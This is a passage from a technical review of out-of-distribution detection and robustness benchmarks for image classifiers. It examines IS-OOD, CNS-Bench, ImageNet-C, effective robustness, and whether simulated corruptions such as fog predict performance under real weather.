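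1. Write sets of three short texts, such as "a photo of a van", "a photo of a tractor" and "a sketch of a van". The second changes only the subject and the third only the style.
2. Learn a matrix W that converts a feature list f into a new list fW of the same length. The first half is the semantic part and the second half is the covariate part.
3. Train W so that the sketch of a van is closer to the original text than the tractor is in the semantic half, and further away in the covariate half. A penalty keeps W nearly orthogonal, which means that it rotates the features without losing information.
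4. Apply the same W to images, on the assumption that CLIP represents images and texts in the same way.

The semantic shift of a test image x is then its distance to the nearest ID image z in the semantic half:

D(x) = min over z of dist(x_sem, z_sem),

where dist is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists. The covariate shift uses the other half. In practice, Long and colleagues take the tenth-nearest ID image to reduce noise.

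They measured the semantic and covariate distance of 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images from the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes and divided each distance into eight levels, giving an 8 × 8 grid of 64 subsets. Low semantic levels contain subspecies of familiar animals, and high ones contain unrelated things such as gaskets. Covariate levels range from ordinary colour photographs of single objects to synthetic pictures and low-resolution monochrome ones. They then tested eight detectors, all using the same ResNet-50 classifier, on each subset that was large enough to serve as OOD data.

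ImageNet-21K has a limited range of styles, so Long and colleagues also generated a second dataset, Syn-IS. They combined class names with 51 style templates, such as "watercolor" and "papercut collage", and had an image generator produce 5,000 pictures for each of the 64 subsets. The table shows how much AUROC changed per level of shift, according to a straight line fitted across the eight levels:

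| Detector | Semantic shift, ImageNet-21K | Covariate shift, ImageNet-21K | Covariate shift, Syn-IS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | +0.056 | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| ODIN | +0.053 | −0.005 | +0.007 |
| Mahalanobis distance | +0.035 | −0.020 | +0.029 |
| Nearest neighbours | +0.066 | −0.022 | +0.017 |
| DICE | +0.045 | −0.013 | −0.001 |
| ASH | +0.056 | −0.017 | +0.008 |
| GradNorm | +0.013 | −0.006 | −0.007 |
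| RankFeat | +0.008 | +0.008 | −0.010 |

The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input is from the known classes in the classifier's feature space. DICE keeps only the most important weights in the last layer, and RankFeat removes the strongest component of the features.

Long and colleagues report that most detectors gained "nearly 40%" in AUROC from the smallest to the largest semantic shift. The figure is in percentage points. The softmax score gained 0.056 per step over seven steps, a total of 0.39 on AUROC's 0-to-1 scale. By the same calculation, the gain is about 0.46 for nearest neighbours and 0.25 for the Mahalanobis distance, but only 0.09 for GradNorm and 0.06 for RankFeat.

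The ranking of detectors therefore depends on the amount of shift, so a developer's choice should depend on the shift they expect. GradNorm had a higher AUROC than the softmax score over all of ImageNet-21K (0.701 versus 0.680), but a lower one on the subsets with larger semantic shifts (0.730 versus 0.795).

Long and colleagues suggest that GradNorm and RankFeat rely less on semantic content than the other detectors do. On Syn-IS, however, GradNorm gained 0.029 per semantic level, more than the softmax score's 0.023. RankFeat gained only 0.009, so the results support the suggestion more for RankFeat than for GradNorm.

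### Why the effect of covariate shift changed sign

On ImageNet-21K, more covariate shift made novel images harder to detect for seven of the eight detectors and easier for RankFeat. On Syn-IS, the effect reversed for six of the eight. More shift made novel images easier to detect for the softmax score, ODIN, the Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and ASH, and harder for RankFeat.

Long and colleagues propose that a moderate change of style obscures the new object, while an extreme style such as papercut is so unusual that the detector responds to the style itself. If so, the AUROC for novel objects would first fall and then rise as their style moved further from the training data. That would matter for gradual shift, but neither dataset shows both the fall and the rise.

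Other differences between the datasets could also explain the reversal. Long and colleagues found that detectors did better on generated images than on real ones at low semantic levels, which they attribute to patterns the generator leaves in its images. They also assigned the Syn-IS levels before generating any images, by comparing each prompt's text with ImageNet's photographs. A level on Syn-IS may therefore not correspond to the same level on ImageNet-21K.

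The uneven grid also skews the averages, because semantic and covariate shift tend to occur together in ImageNet-21K. At the highest covariate level, the four lowest semantic levels contain only 207 images in total, and Long and colleagues left out subsets that were too small. The average at that level therefore comes mainly from images with large semantic shifts, which are easier for most detectors. This should have raised the AUROC, but it fell, so covariate shift probably harms detection on ImageNet-21K more than the table shows.

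The table also does not show whether detectors respond more to semantic or to covariate shift. Long and colleagues conclude that semantic shift matters more. Noda and colleagues state the opposite, so they take the ID and OOD images in their benchmark from the same source. But one semantic level and one covariate level are not equal amounts of shift, and the result depends on how widely each kind of shift varies in the data. On Syn-IS, which has a wider range of styles, the Mahalanobis distance gained slightly more per covariate level than per semantic level.

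### How far to trust CLIP's distances

*Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls how far an image is OOD "inherently challenging to define" and notes that semantic and covariate shift can be entangled. IS-OOD uses CLIP to define the amount of each shift, so any error in CLIP's features becomes an error in the grid.

Long and colleagues checked the split by classifying ImageNet photographs, comparing each half of the features with class names. The full CLIP features reached 70.1% accuracy and the semantic half 67.5%, so the split lost very little semantic information. The covariate half reached 7.3%, which they consider extremely low, but guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. The covariate half therefore still carries some information about class, and a new kind of object can register partly as a change of style.

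The split also depends on a choice about what counts as style. Long and colleagues treat all ImageNet-21K classes, including "beach" and "snow", as semantic content. Snow on the road could therefore raise the semantic shift of a roadside camera's image of a van, even though the vehicle's class hasn't changed.

CLIP's full features also miss some visual differences. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for pairs of images that have a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, a model trained on images without text. *un²CLIP* (2025) lists the nine kinds of visual difference covered by a benchmark of such pairs, which CLIP often misreads. They include orientation, colour, number, viewpoint and object state. CLIP's distances might therefore understate the shift if the roadside camera slowly tilted on its mount or its colours faded. However, the pairs came from a deliberate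 search for failures, so they don't show how common the problem is among the images in IS-OOD.

Some evidence supports using CLIP to measure distance. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) uses two CLIP models of different sizes to measure the similarity between ImageNet's training images and six test sets, and finds that the two models' results correlate strongly. The distances are therefore not specific to one network. But both models belong to the CLIP family and may make the same errors, so repeating the sort with DINOv2 would be a stronger check.

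*A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) describes an earlier method that doesn't use CLIP. It sorts new classes by how confident the tested classifier is on them, and uses percentiles to form levels from 0 to 10. Level 10 holds the classes that are hardest to detect, so "severity" here means difficulty rather than distance from the training data. Long and colleagues object that a classifier trained only on ID data may score new classes poorly. They prefer to use CLIP, a separate model, because they assume its training data covered all the kinds of image in the benchmark.

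Both methods are partly circular. Sorting by a model's confidence guarantees that detection gets harder from level to level, at least on average. Sorting by CLIP favours detectors whose features resemble CLIP's. Long and colleagues suggest that GradNorm and RankFeat may use low-level features that CLIP can't extract. If so, their flat results show that they measure unusualness differently from CLIP, which is not necessarily a fault.

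The benchmark also doesn't resolve the paradox of the heap, because Long and colleagues still count every image in a subset as OOD when they compute an AUROC, including the elephants at level 1. The grid shows how the result depends on where the border lies, but an operator has to choose a threshold.

### Amount and kind of shift

IS-OOD describes each image with two numbers, but the detectors it tests return only one. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) argue that one number is not enough, because the right response depends on the kind of shift. An operator may want to discard corrupted images but collect images of new objects for retraining. If a van in fog and a cargo bike both score 0.5, the operator can't tell from the score which to discard and which to collect.

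They prove a general version of this. If different images can have the same score, the relative frequency of those images can change while the number of images at each score stays the same. Two different changes of this kind produce two shifted distributions with exactly the same scores as the original data, so no test that uses only the score can distinguish them. The proof shows that such shifts exist, but not that they are common. The same construction works for a list of several scores if different images can share the same list, so extra scores reduce the problem without eliminating it.

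Their method, DISC, uses a diffusion model, which learns to generate images by removing noise in steps. They train it on ID data, add noise to each test image at several strengths, and have the model remove the noise. At each strength, they compare the noisy and cleaned versions by pixel differences, structure, perceptual similarity, texture and other measures. These comparisons produce a long list of numbers for each image.

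For ordinary detection with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, DISC was no better than existing detectors, with an AUROC of 0.826 against 0.842 for the Mahalanobis distance. Jaziri and colleagues also trained a small network to identify which of several OOD sources an image came from, such as mirrored photographs, images with blacked-out pixels or pictures of butterflies. Its accuracy was 71.3% using DISC and at most 52.9% using any one existing score. Combining all the existing scores gave 70.8%, so the diffusion model added almost nothing on CIFAR-10 beyond the gain from using several numbers instead of one. On ImageNet the diffusion model made a large difference, with an accuracy of 62.0% for DISC and 33.7% for the combined scores.

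These results concern the kind of shift, not its amount. Each kind is a separate dataset or alteration, so the network may recognise the source of an image by incidental differences, as detectors do in held-out dataset tests. Training the network requires labelled examples of each kind, which an operator may not have when a new shift begins. DISC is also slower than ordinary detectors because it runs the diffusion model at several noise strengths.

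### Corruptions at fixed severities

Making images gives researchers direct control over severity. The standard early example is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built by altering ImageNet's validation photographs with simple algorithms. Its 15 corruptions fall into four groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
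- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

At five severities each, they make 75 versions of the test set. To summarise them, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a classifier's error rates over the five severities of a corruption c and divide by the same total for AlexNet, an older network:

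CE(c) = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅).

Here E₁ to E₅ are the classifier's error rates and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for differences in difficulty between corruptions. The mean over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE), usually given as a percentage.

A classifier can have a low mCE even if its accuracy falls steeply on corrupted images. One whose error rises from 10% to 30% makes fewer mistakes on those images than one whose error rises from 25% to 35%, but it loses twice as much accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative version of mCE, which subtracts the error on clean images from each term. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7% was well below AlexNet's 100%, but relative robustness had hardly changed between the two generations of networks, so most of the apparent progress came from better accuracy on clean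 images.

Both measures average over severity, so they can't show where a classifier begins to fail. Severity levels also aren't comparable between corruptions, because level 3 fog and level 3 noise may hide very different amounts of the object. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) instead ties severity to perceived image quality, on a continuous range from the original image to one with no visible information. Its tests with 14 corruptions found weaknesses that existing benchmarks had missed and a larger gap between networks and people than previously known.

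ImageNet-C has also become easier for reasons unrelated to robustness. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that models now train on huge collections of web images, which contain blur, noise and compression. A high score may only mean that the model has seen the corruption before. They designed six distortions that are rare on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and chose five intensities so that accuracy would fall from nearly perfect to chance. The standard deviation of accuracy between models was about 27 percentage points on these images, compared with about 10 on older benchmarks.

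Severity is therefore relative to a model's training data. Heavy blur may be a large shift for a classifier trained on clean summer photographs and no shift for one trained on web images. The solution in LAION-C makes the test less realistic, because a road camera would not produce a mosaic of smaller pictures.

### Generating images on a sliding scale

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) tried to combine adjustable severity with realistic images in *CNS-Bench*. Simple algorithms can whiten a photograph, but they can't make snow settle on a roof. A text-to-image generator can, but the prompt "a van in heavy snow" produces one fixed amount of snow and may change the van as well. Dünkel and colleagues built the benchmark in five steps, using the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 2.0.

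Pictures from Stable Diffusion differ from ImageNet photographs even without added shift. To reduce this difference, the researchers used textual inversion, which learns a new "word" for each class from ImageNet's images. ResNet-50 then classified 74% of the unshifted pictures correctly, up from 68% with ordinary prompts. Some difference remains, so part of any classifier's error may come from the generator.

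**2. Train a slider for each class and shift.** A LoRA adapter is a small set of changes to a model's weights. Dünkel and colleagues trained each adapter to move the generator from "van", say, towards "van in heavy snow". The weights used to generate an image are

θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA,

where θ is the original weights, θ_LoRA is the learned change and s is the severity. At s = 0 there is no added snow, and larger values add more. With 100 classes and 14 shifts, they trained 1,400 adapters.

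A diffusion model sets an image's overall layout in the early steps and its details later. The slider's adapter is active only for the last 75% of the steps, so the object mostly keeps its shape and position while the snow builds up around it.

**4. Generate a series.** Each series has six images, generated from the same random noise at s = 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Fifty series for each combination of class and shift make 420,000 images.

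**5. Filtering.** A strong slider setting can change a saxophone so much that nobody would call it one. A filter removes such images because it would be unfair to penalize a classifier for misidentifying them.

The 14 shifts consist of eight styles, such as cartoon, painting and tattoo, and six outdoor conditions: snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm. Sliders can also be added together, for example to make a snowy cartoon.

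The value of s is a generator setting and doesn't guarantee a visible shift. In a user study, people could clearly identify the shift in 24% of images at s = 1, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2 and 84% at 2.5. Dünkel and colleagues also used CLIP to check whether each increase of 0.5 in s brought an image closer to the description of the shift, and found that this happened in only 73% of cases. In a series labelled as increasing snow, some steps may therefore add no snow or slightly reduce it.

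### Filtering out images that have lost their class

The filter runs four checks on each image and removes the image if at least two fail. Two checks use CLIP to compare the image with text that names the class, alone in one check and together with the shift in the other. The other two compare the image with the unshifted image from the same series, one using CLIP features and the other DINOv2 features.

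To test the filter, Dünkel and colleagues had people label the difficult cases among thousands of snow and cartoon images. Of 2,966 images that were recognisable at s = 0, 2,906 were still clearly in their class at s = 1, but only 2,110 were at s = 2.5, the top of the slider's scale. The shift was no longer purely covariate for the other 29%, because they were no longer clear examples of their class.

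The filter caught 88% of the out-of-class images and wrongly removed 12% of the good ones. A filter based only on CLIP's text comparison caught 90% but wrongly removed 36%. In a later check of 300 images from the finished benchmark, people judged three to be out of class.

The final dataset has 192,168 images, or 32,028 at each of the six severities. Dünkel and colleagues kept a series only if all six images passed, which removed more than half of the original 70,000 series. Every severity therefore shows the same objects, so results can be compared across severities. But the filtering also favours objects that remain easy to recognise under heavy shift, so the measured decline in accuracy may be too small.

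The filter may also favour the tested classifiers that are built on CLIP or DINOv2. It removes images that either model scores as unlike the original class, so these classifiers may do well partly because the filter has already removed the images they would get wrong.

### Rankings that change with severity

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers. Accuracy averaged over all 14 shifts was as follows for four of them:

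| Classifier | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 | s = 2 | s = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| DeiT3-B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

The CLIP model ranks last at the lowest severities and first at the highest. A test at s = 1 would rank it below ResNet-50, and a test at s = 2.5 would put it ten percentage points ahead. The filter may account for some of this advantage, but rankings also changed among classifiers unrelated to CLIP. With painting styles, a standard vision transformer (ViT) outperformed the other architectures at low severity but did worse than them at high severity. With cartoon styles, the order stayed the same at all severities. Dünkel and colleagues also found changes in ranking when they applied ImageNet-C's contrast corruption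 at seven severities, so the effect isn't limited to generated images.

The choice of summary measure also affects which model ranks higher. ConvNeXt-B made fewer errors in total than DeiT3-B, with a mean corruption error of 0.359 against 0.396, on a scale where AlexNet scores 1. But DeiT3-B lost less accuracy as the shift increased, with a relative corruption error of 0.610 against 0.686. If shifts at the roadside camera will mostly be mild, ConvNeXt-B is the better choice. The case for DeiT3-B is stronger if conditions will keep getting worse, although at s = 2.5 it only matches ConvNeXt-B.

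### Failure points

A series of images also shows when a classifier first goes wrong on a particular object. Dünkel and colleagues define the failure point as the smallest severity at which the classifier gives the wrong label:

failure point = min{s : f(X(s)) ≠ c},

where X(s) is the image at severity s, f is the classifier and c is the correct class. Suppose the roadside camera's developers make a fog series for four vehicles:

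| Vehicle | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Failure point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Right | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2 |
| Van | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong | 1 |
| Lorry | Right | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2 |
| Bus | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right | None |
| **Accuracy** | **100%** | **100%** | **75%** | **100%** | **50%** | **25%** | |

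One vehicle first fails at s = 1, two first fail at s = 2, and one never fails within the range. Accuracy at s = 1.5 is 100%, even though the classifier got the van wrong in thinner fog, at s = 1. The failure points record that error, but they are only as precise as the spacing of the severities, so the car's true failure point could be anywhere above 1.5 and up to 2.

On the real benchmark, failures accumulated gradually as snow increased. With cartoon styles, many classifiers failed abruptly at about s = 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that this may be because "comic book" is an ImageNet class, so a cartoon of a dog can look like a page from a comic. Two good classifiers differed on the painting style. DeiT3's failures increased steadily, while ConvNeXt's rose sharply at s = 1.5. An operator who monitors performance has more time to react to a steady decline.

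### Accuracy, detection and time

CNS-Bench measures classifier accuracy and includes no OOD scores, thresholds or alarms, so its rankings don't show how well an OOD detector would work with a given classifier.

Evaluators could use the same series to test detectors by comparing the severity at which a detector first flags an object with the classifier's failure point. Suppose a detector flags the lorry from s = 1.5 and the van from s = 2. The classifier's failure point is 2 for the lorry and 1 for the van, so the detector flags the lorry one step before the classifier's first mistake but flags the van two steps too late. A detector that flagged every vehicle at s = 0.5 would always be early but would also reject many images that the classifier labels correctly.

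IS-OOD and CNS-Bench both grade the amount of shift, but neither has a time order. In IS-OOD, images at semantic levels 3 and 4 are different photographs of different things. In CNS-Bench, the six images of a series show the same scene under increasing shift, but the classifier labels each image separately.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also made a companion dataset, ImageNet-P, of short image sequences. Each sequence has more than 30 frames, and in most of them every frame is a slightly altered version of the one before. In one type, for example, a photograph slides sideways one pixel at a time. They counted how often the predicted class changed between frames. They deliberately kept the changes small, so the last frame is still close to the original. The sequences therefore test whether predictions are stable under tiny changes, but can't show what happens as a shift builds up.

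A researcher who added a schedule for s to make CNS-Bench gradual would also need to use a new vehicle at each step instead of repeating the same one six times. A roadside camera records different vehicles as fog thickens, so a monitor has to separate the slow change in the fog from the ordinary variation in traffic.

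## Whether simulated shifts predict results on real ones

Simulated fog is easy to produce and adjust, but the highway authority needs to know how its camera will perform in real fog. A simulation could rank competing classifiers correctly without giving the right accuracy for any of them. Even if the ranking and the accuracies were both right, the simulation could still give wrong results about which training methods help. Studies of simulated shifts have reached conflicting conclusions partly because they tested different things.

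### Effective robustness

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions. They call a shift synthetic if it comes from altering existing images, and natural if the images are unmodified. Their synthetic tests included adversarial attacks, which are tiny pixel changes chosen to fool a classifier, and 38 corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog. Their natural tests included ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet (objects photographed in a variety of scenes) and frames from two video collections.

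Among the 78 classifiers with standard training, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images predicted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly. A classifier that does well on ImageNet-V2 may therefore just be better in general, with no special ability to handle shift.

To remove this effect, Taori and colleagues fitted a line to the standard classifiers and measured how far any other classifier lies above or below it. They call this distance effective robustness:

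ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁(f) is classifier f's accuracy on ordinary images, acc₂(f) is its accuracy on shifted images, and β gives the shifted accuracy that is typical for a standard classifier with the same acc₁. Suppose standard classifiers with 80% accuracy on ImageNet usually reach 68% on a set of new photographs. A classifier with 80% on ImageNet and 71% on the new photographs has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

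A classifier can gain effective robustness and still become less accurate on shifted data. ResNet-50 networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 4.3 points on one test of neighbouring video frames. But they were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network with ordinary training, because they had lost so much accuracy overall. Taori and colleagues therefore also report the difference in accuracy on shifted data between a network with such training and the same network without it, which they call relative robustness.

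The line need not slope upwards on every dataset. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports cases where better ID performance goes with worse OOD performance.

### Corruptions compared with natural shifts

After Taori and colleagues removed the effect of ordinary accuracy, corruption tests predicted little. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. With standard classifiers excluded, the correlation with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was 0.24 for robustness to corruptions and −0.05 for robustness to adversarial attacks. Robustness to corruptions was a better predictor of results on the two sets of video frames, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.52, but its correlation with results on ObjectNet was −0.01.

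The answer depends heavily on the natural dataset, as one of their ResNet-50 networks shows. Its developers trained it with DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that distort the training images. It classified 58% of corrupted images correctly, compared with 42% for an ordinary ResNet-50. On ImageNet-V2, its effective robustness was −0.1 points, so it did no better than its ordinary accuracy would predict. On the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R, its effective robustness was 10.2 points.

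The small range of results on ImageNet-V2 may also weaken the correlation there. Even the best classifiers were only about 2 points above the line, so random variation in a few hundred test images could change their ranking.

Averaging over many corruptions also hides large differences between them. The table shows correlations for four corruptions. In the last column, a classifier has to label the worst frame within a short stretch of video, which tests whether small natural changes upset it:

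| Corruption | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet | Video frames | Worst nearby frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.64 |

No corruption predicted every natural shift well. Classifiers that did well in simulated fog tended to do worse on nearby video frames. Adversarially trained networks may explain this, since they were stable from frame to frame but did unusually badly on some corruptions that affect the whole image, such as reduced contrast.

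These correlations also depend on how the altered images are saved. The figures in the table are for images saved as JPEG files. Without that step, the correlation between brightness and ObjectNet falls from 0.48 to 0.11. A high correlation also doesn't mean that training on the corruption helps. A ResNet-50 trained on brightened images was 0.3 points below the line on ImageNet-V2, about the same as an ordinary ResNet-50.

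All of these classifiers date from 2020 or earlier, before CLIP and other models trained on huge collections of captioned web images. The coefficients may differ for current models, but effective robustness is still a useful way to separate resistance to shift from general accuracy.

### Choosing corruptions that predict better

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tested whether a better selection of corruptions would predict natural shifts more accurately. Their method had four steps:

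1. Take 40 corruptions and measure how much each pair overlaps. Two corruptions overlap if training a network on one makes it more robust to the other.
2. Group corruptions with similar patterns of overlap. This produced six categories, five of which roughly correspond to spatial changes, blur, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortion. The sixth is a mixture.
3. Draw many random sets of corruptions, varying the number of categories and the number of corruptions from each.
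4. For 21 classifiers, correlate the average loss of accuracy on each set with the loss on five natural datasets: ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A (photographs that ResNet-50 networks misclassify) and ImageNet-Sketch (drawings).

Sets of corruptions correlated better with the natural datasets when they covered more categories. Sets of six corruptions had an average correlation of 0.668 if they came from two categories and 0.716 if they came from all six. Spreading the corruptions evenly across categories also helped. Among sets of 12 corruptions covering all six categories, the average fell from 0.740 for the most balanced sets to 0.680 for the least balanced. The best sets had three corruptions from each category and averaged 0.748, compared with 0.702 for ImageNet-C and 0.650 for ImageNet-P.

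The improvement over ImageNet-C is small for a study of 21 classifiers. If the classifiers were independent, the 95% confidence interval around a single correlation of 0.75 would run from about 0.47 to 0.89. There was no improvement on ImageNet-V2, where the new sets averaged 0.785 and the two older benchmarks scored 0.857 and 0.920. Laugros and colleagues could not explain this exception.

One likely reason is that they measured robustness as a loss of accuracy, which doesn't fully remove the effect of ordinary accuracy. They describe their 21 classifiers as comparably accurate on ordinary images, but these include ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which Taori and colleagues measured at 70% and 76% on ImageNet. If better classifiers lose less accuracy on both corrupted and new photographs, the two losses will correlate even if robustness to corruption contributes nothing. This effect should be strongest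 on ImageNet-V2, because ordinary accuracy predicts results on it so well.

### Simulated and real weather

For a road camera, bad weather is a more likely shift than sketches. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) compares simulated corruptions with real ones for semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The models were trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes photographed in typical weather. The simulated test applied ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions to Cityscapes images at severity 3. The real test used ACDC, a dataset of similar street scenes photographed in fog, rain and snow and at night.

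They scored each model by mean intersection over union. For each class, this divides the area where the prediction and the correct answer overlap by the total area that either covers, and then averages over classes. The average score over all 15 corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with the score on ACDC. The worst score over the 15 corruptions predicted ACDC slightly better. Individual corruptions varied widely:

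| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The results for fog and night are too weak to support Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that researchers do not need to photograph real bad weather to compare models. With a correlation of 0.349, results in simulated fog account for only about 12% of the variation between models in real fog. Part of the reason may be that ImageNet-C's fog does not depend on distance, while real fog hides a distant car more than a near one. The weak result for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter.

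Simulated frost, which lays a picture of ice crystals over the photograph, predicted performance in real fog much better than simulated fog did. Simulated snow looked different from real snow but predicted performance in it well. A corruption can therefore be a good proxy without resembling the real condition, as long as the same models do badly on both. Researchers can't tell from a corruption's appearance whether it will work, so they need to check each one against real images.

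These correlations use raw scores, with no adjustment for performance in clear weather. The models range from U-Net, published in 2015, to InternImage from 2023, so much of the correlation may come from newer models doing better overall. The study also used only one severity level, so it can't show whether the relation holds as weather worsens.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) also concludes that synthetic corruptions can serve as a proxy, but Agnihotri and colleagues took their models from SemSegBench, so this is not independent confirmation.

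### Generated weather and photographs

Dünkel and colleagues checked CNS-Bench, their benchmark of generated images with adjustable shifts, against real photographs by comparing absolute accuracy on the two. The photographs came from OOD-CV, which covers ten kinds of object under individually labelled changes, including weather. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's 8,627 training images, then tested it on OOD-CV's weather photographs and on generated images of the same ten kinds of object with snow, rain or fog at severities up to 3.

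On the generated images, accuracy stayed at about 95% up to a severity of 1.5 and began to fall at 2, most steeply in fog. It never fell as low as the accuracy on real photographs:

| Weather in OOD-CV | Photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 273 | 70.3% |
| Rain | 74 | 66.2% |
| Fog | 24 | 62.5% |
| Unclear | 129 | 66.7% |

OOD-CV labels these photographs only as "weather", so Dünkel and colleagues used CLIP to sort them into snow, rain and fog. The fog figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 24 photographs, and its 95% interval runs from about 43% to 79%. The overall gap is still clear, and a developer who relied on the generated images would have greatly overestimated the classifier's accuracy in bad weather.

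Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the real photographs contain difficulties besides weather, such as poor image quality, small images and noise. They show examples in which the object is partly hidden or outside the frame. The classifier did about as badly on photographs with unclear weather as on those with obvious snow or rain, so weather may not have been the main problem. But CLIP tended to choose "unclear" whenever there was doubt, so many of the "unclear" photographs may show some bad weather.

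The generated images may also be too easy. An image generator tends to produce typical, well-framed objects, and its snow may cover less of each object than real snow does. To separate these explanations, researchers would need real photographs from the same source in clear weather. If the classifier also scored about 70% on those, other difficulties would explain the gap, but if it scored 95%, the simulated weather would be too mild. Dünkel and colleagues do not report this comparison.

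Even if they are right, the result limits what the simulation can predict. Isolating snow helps show its effect, but a roadside camera in January is exposed to snow, dirt and poor light together.

A separate experiment suggests that the generated shifts share something with real ones. When Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on an equal mix of CNS-Bench and ImageNet images, its accuracy rose from 27% to 38% on ImageNet-R and fell from 80% to 78% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. However, they had modelled eight of their shifts on the styles in ImageNet-R, so the result is little evidence that the simulated fog and snow resemble the real thing.

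### Why the findings are compatible

Suppose the authority tests five classifiers on clear images, simulated fog and real fog. If a straight line is fitted to each fog test, the expected accuracy is 10 points below clear accuracy in simulated fog and 30 points below it in real fog. The last two columns show how far each classifier is from its expected accuracy:

| Classifier | Clear | Simulated fog | Real fog | Difference, simulated | Difference, real |
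|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 59% | 42% | −1 | +2 |
| B | 74% | 66% | 43% | +2 | −1 |
| C | 78% | 68% | 46% | 0 | −2 |
| D | 82% | 70% | 51% | −2 | −1 |
| E | 86% | 77% | 58% | +1 | +2 |

The two fog tests rank the classifiers in the same order, and the classifiers' accuracies on the two tests have a correlation of 0.93. If the authority only wants the best classifier, it would choose E based on either test.

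Accuracy is much lower in real fog, though, averaging 48% compared with 68% in simulated fog. If the authority requires at least 65%, four of the five classifiers would pass in simulation, but none of them would meet the requirement on the road.

The last two columns have a correlation of exactly 0. Whether a model does better in simulated fog than its clear-weather accuracy would predict gives no information about whether it will do so in real fog. If B's developers had used a new training method to make it robust, the method would seem to have worked in the simulated test but not in the real one.

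The same pattern can explain why Laugros and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.86 between ImageNet-C and ImageNet-V2, while Taori and colleagues found only 0.24 for corruptions. The two studies also used different classifiers, so the method of measurement may not account for the whole difference.

The type of real shift matters too. ACDC contains weather that the corruptions were meant to imitate. ImageNet-V2 is a new collection of ordinary photographs, and there is no particular reason why robustness to noise or fog should help with it. A strong correlation for street scenes in snow is therefore compatible with a weak one for newly collected photographs.

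Adjusting for ordinary accuracy can change which classifier looks more robust, even within a simulation. On CNS-Bench, DeiT3 lost less accuracy than ConvNeXt as measured by relative corruption error. Dünkel and colleagues also fitted a line across 16 classifiers to predict accuracy under shift from ordinary accuracy, then subtracted the prediction from each classifier's actual result. ConvNeXt scored higher than DeiT3 on this measure.

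For gradual shift, the level of accuracy often matters more than the ranking. An operator needs to know when performance will become unacceptable, and a simulation that overestimates accuracy by 20 points will put that moment too late. One possible correction is to find the simulated severity at which accuracy matches the accuracy on a small set of labelled real images. This would not have worked for the OOD-CV comparison, because no severity up to 3 brought accuracy low enough.

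Simulated data can estimate a model's level of performance well in simpler cases. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) describes an experiment that changed the average value of individual input features by different amounts. Generated data gave better estimates of the model's true performance than two methods that shifted or resampled real data. The gradual decline of a road camera is less simple because many features change together, and an operator may not know which ones.

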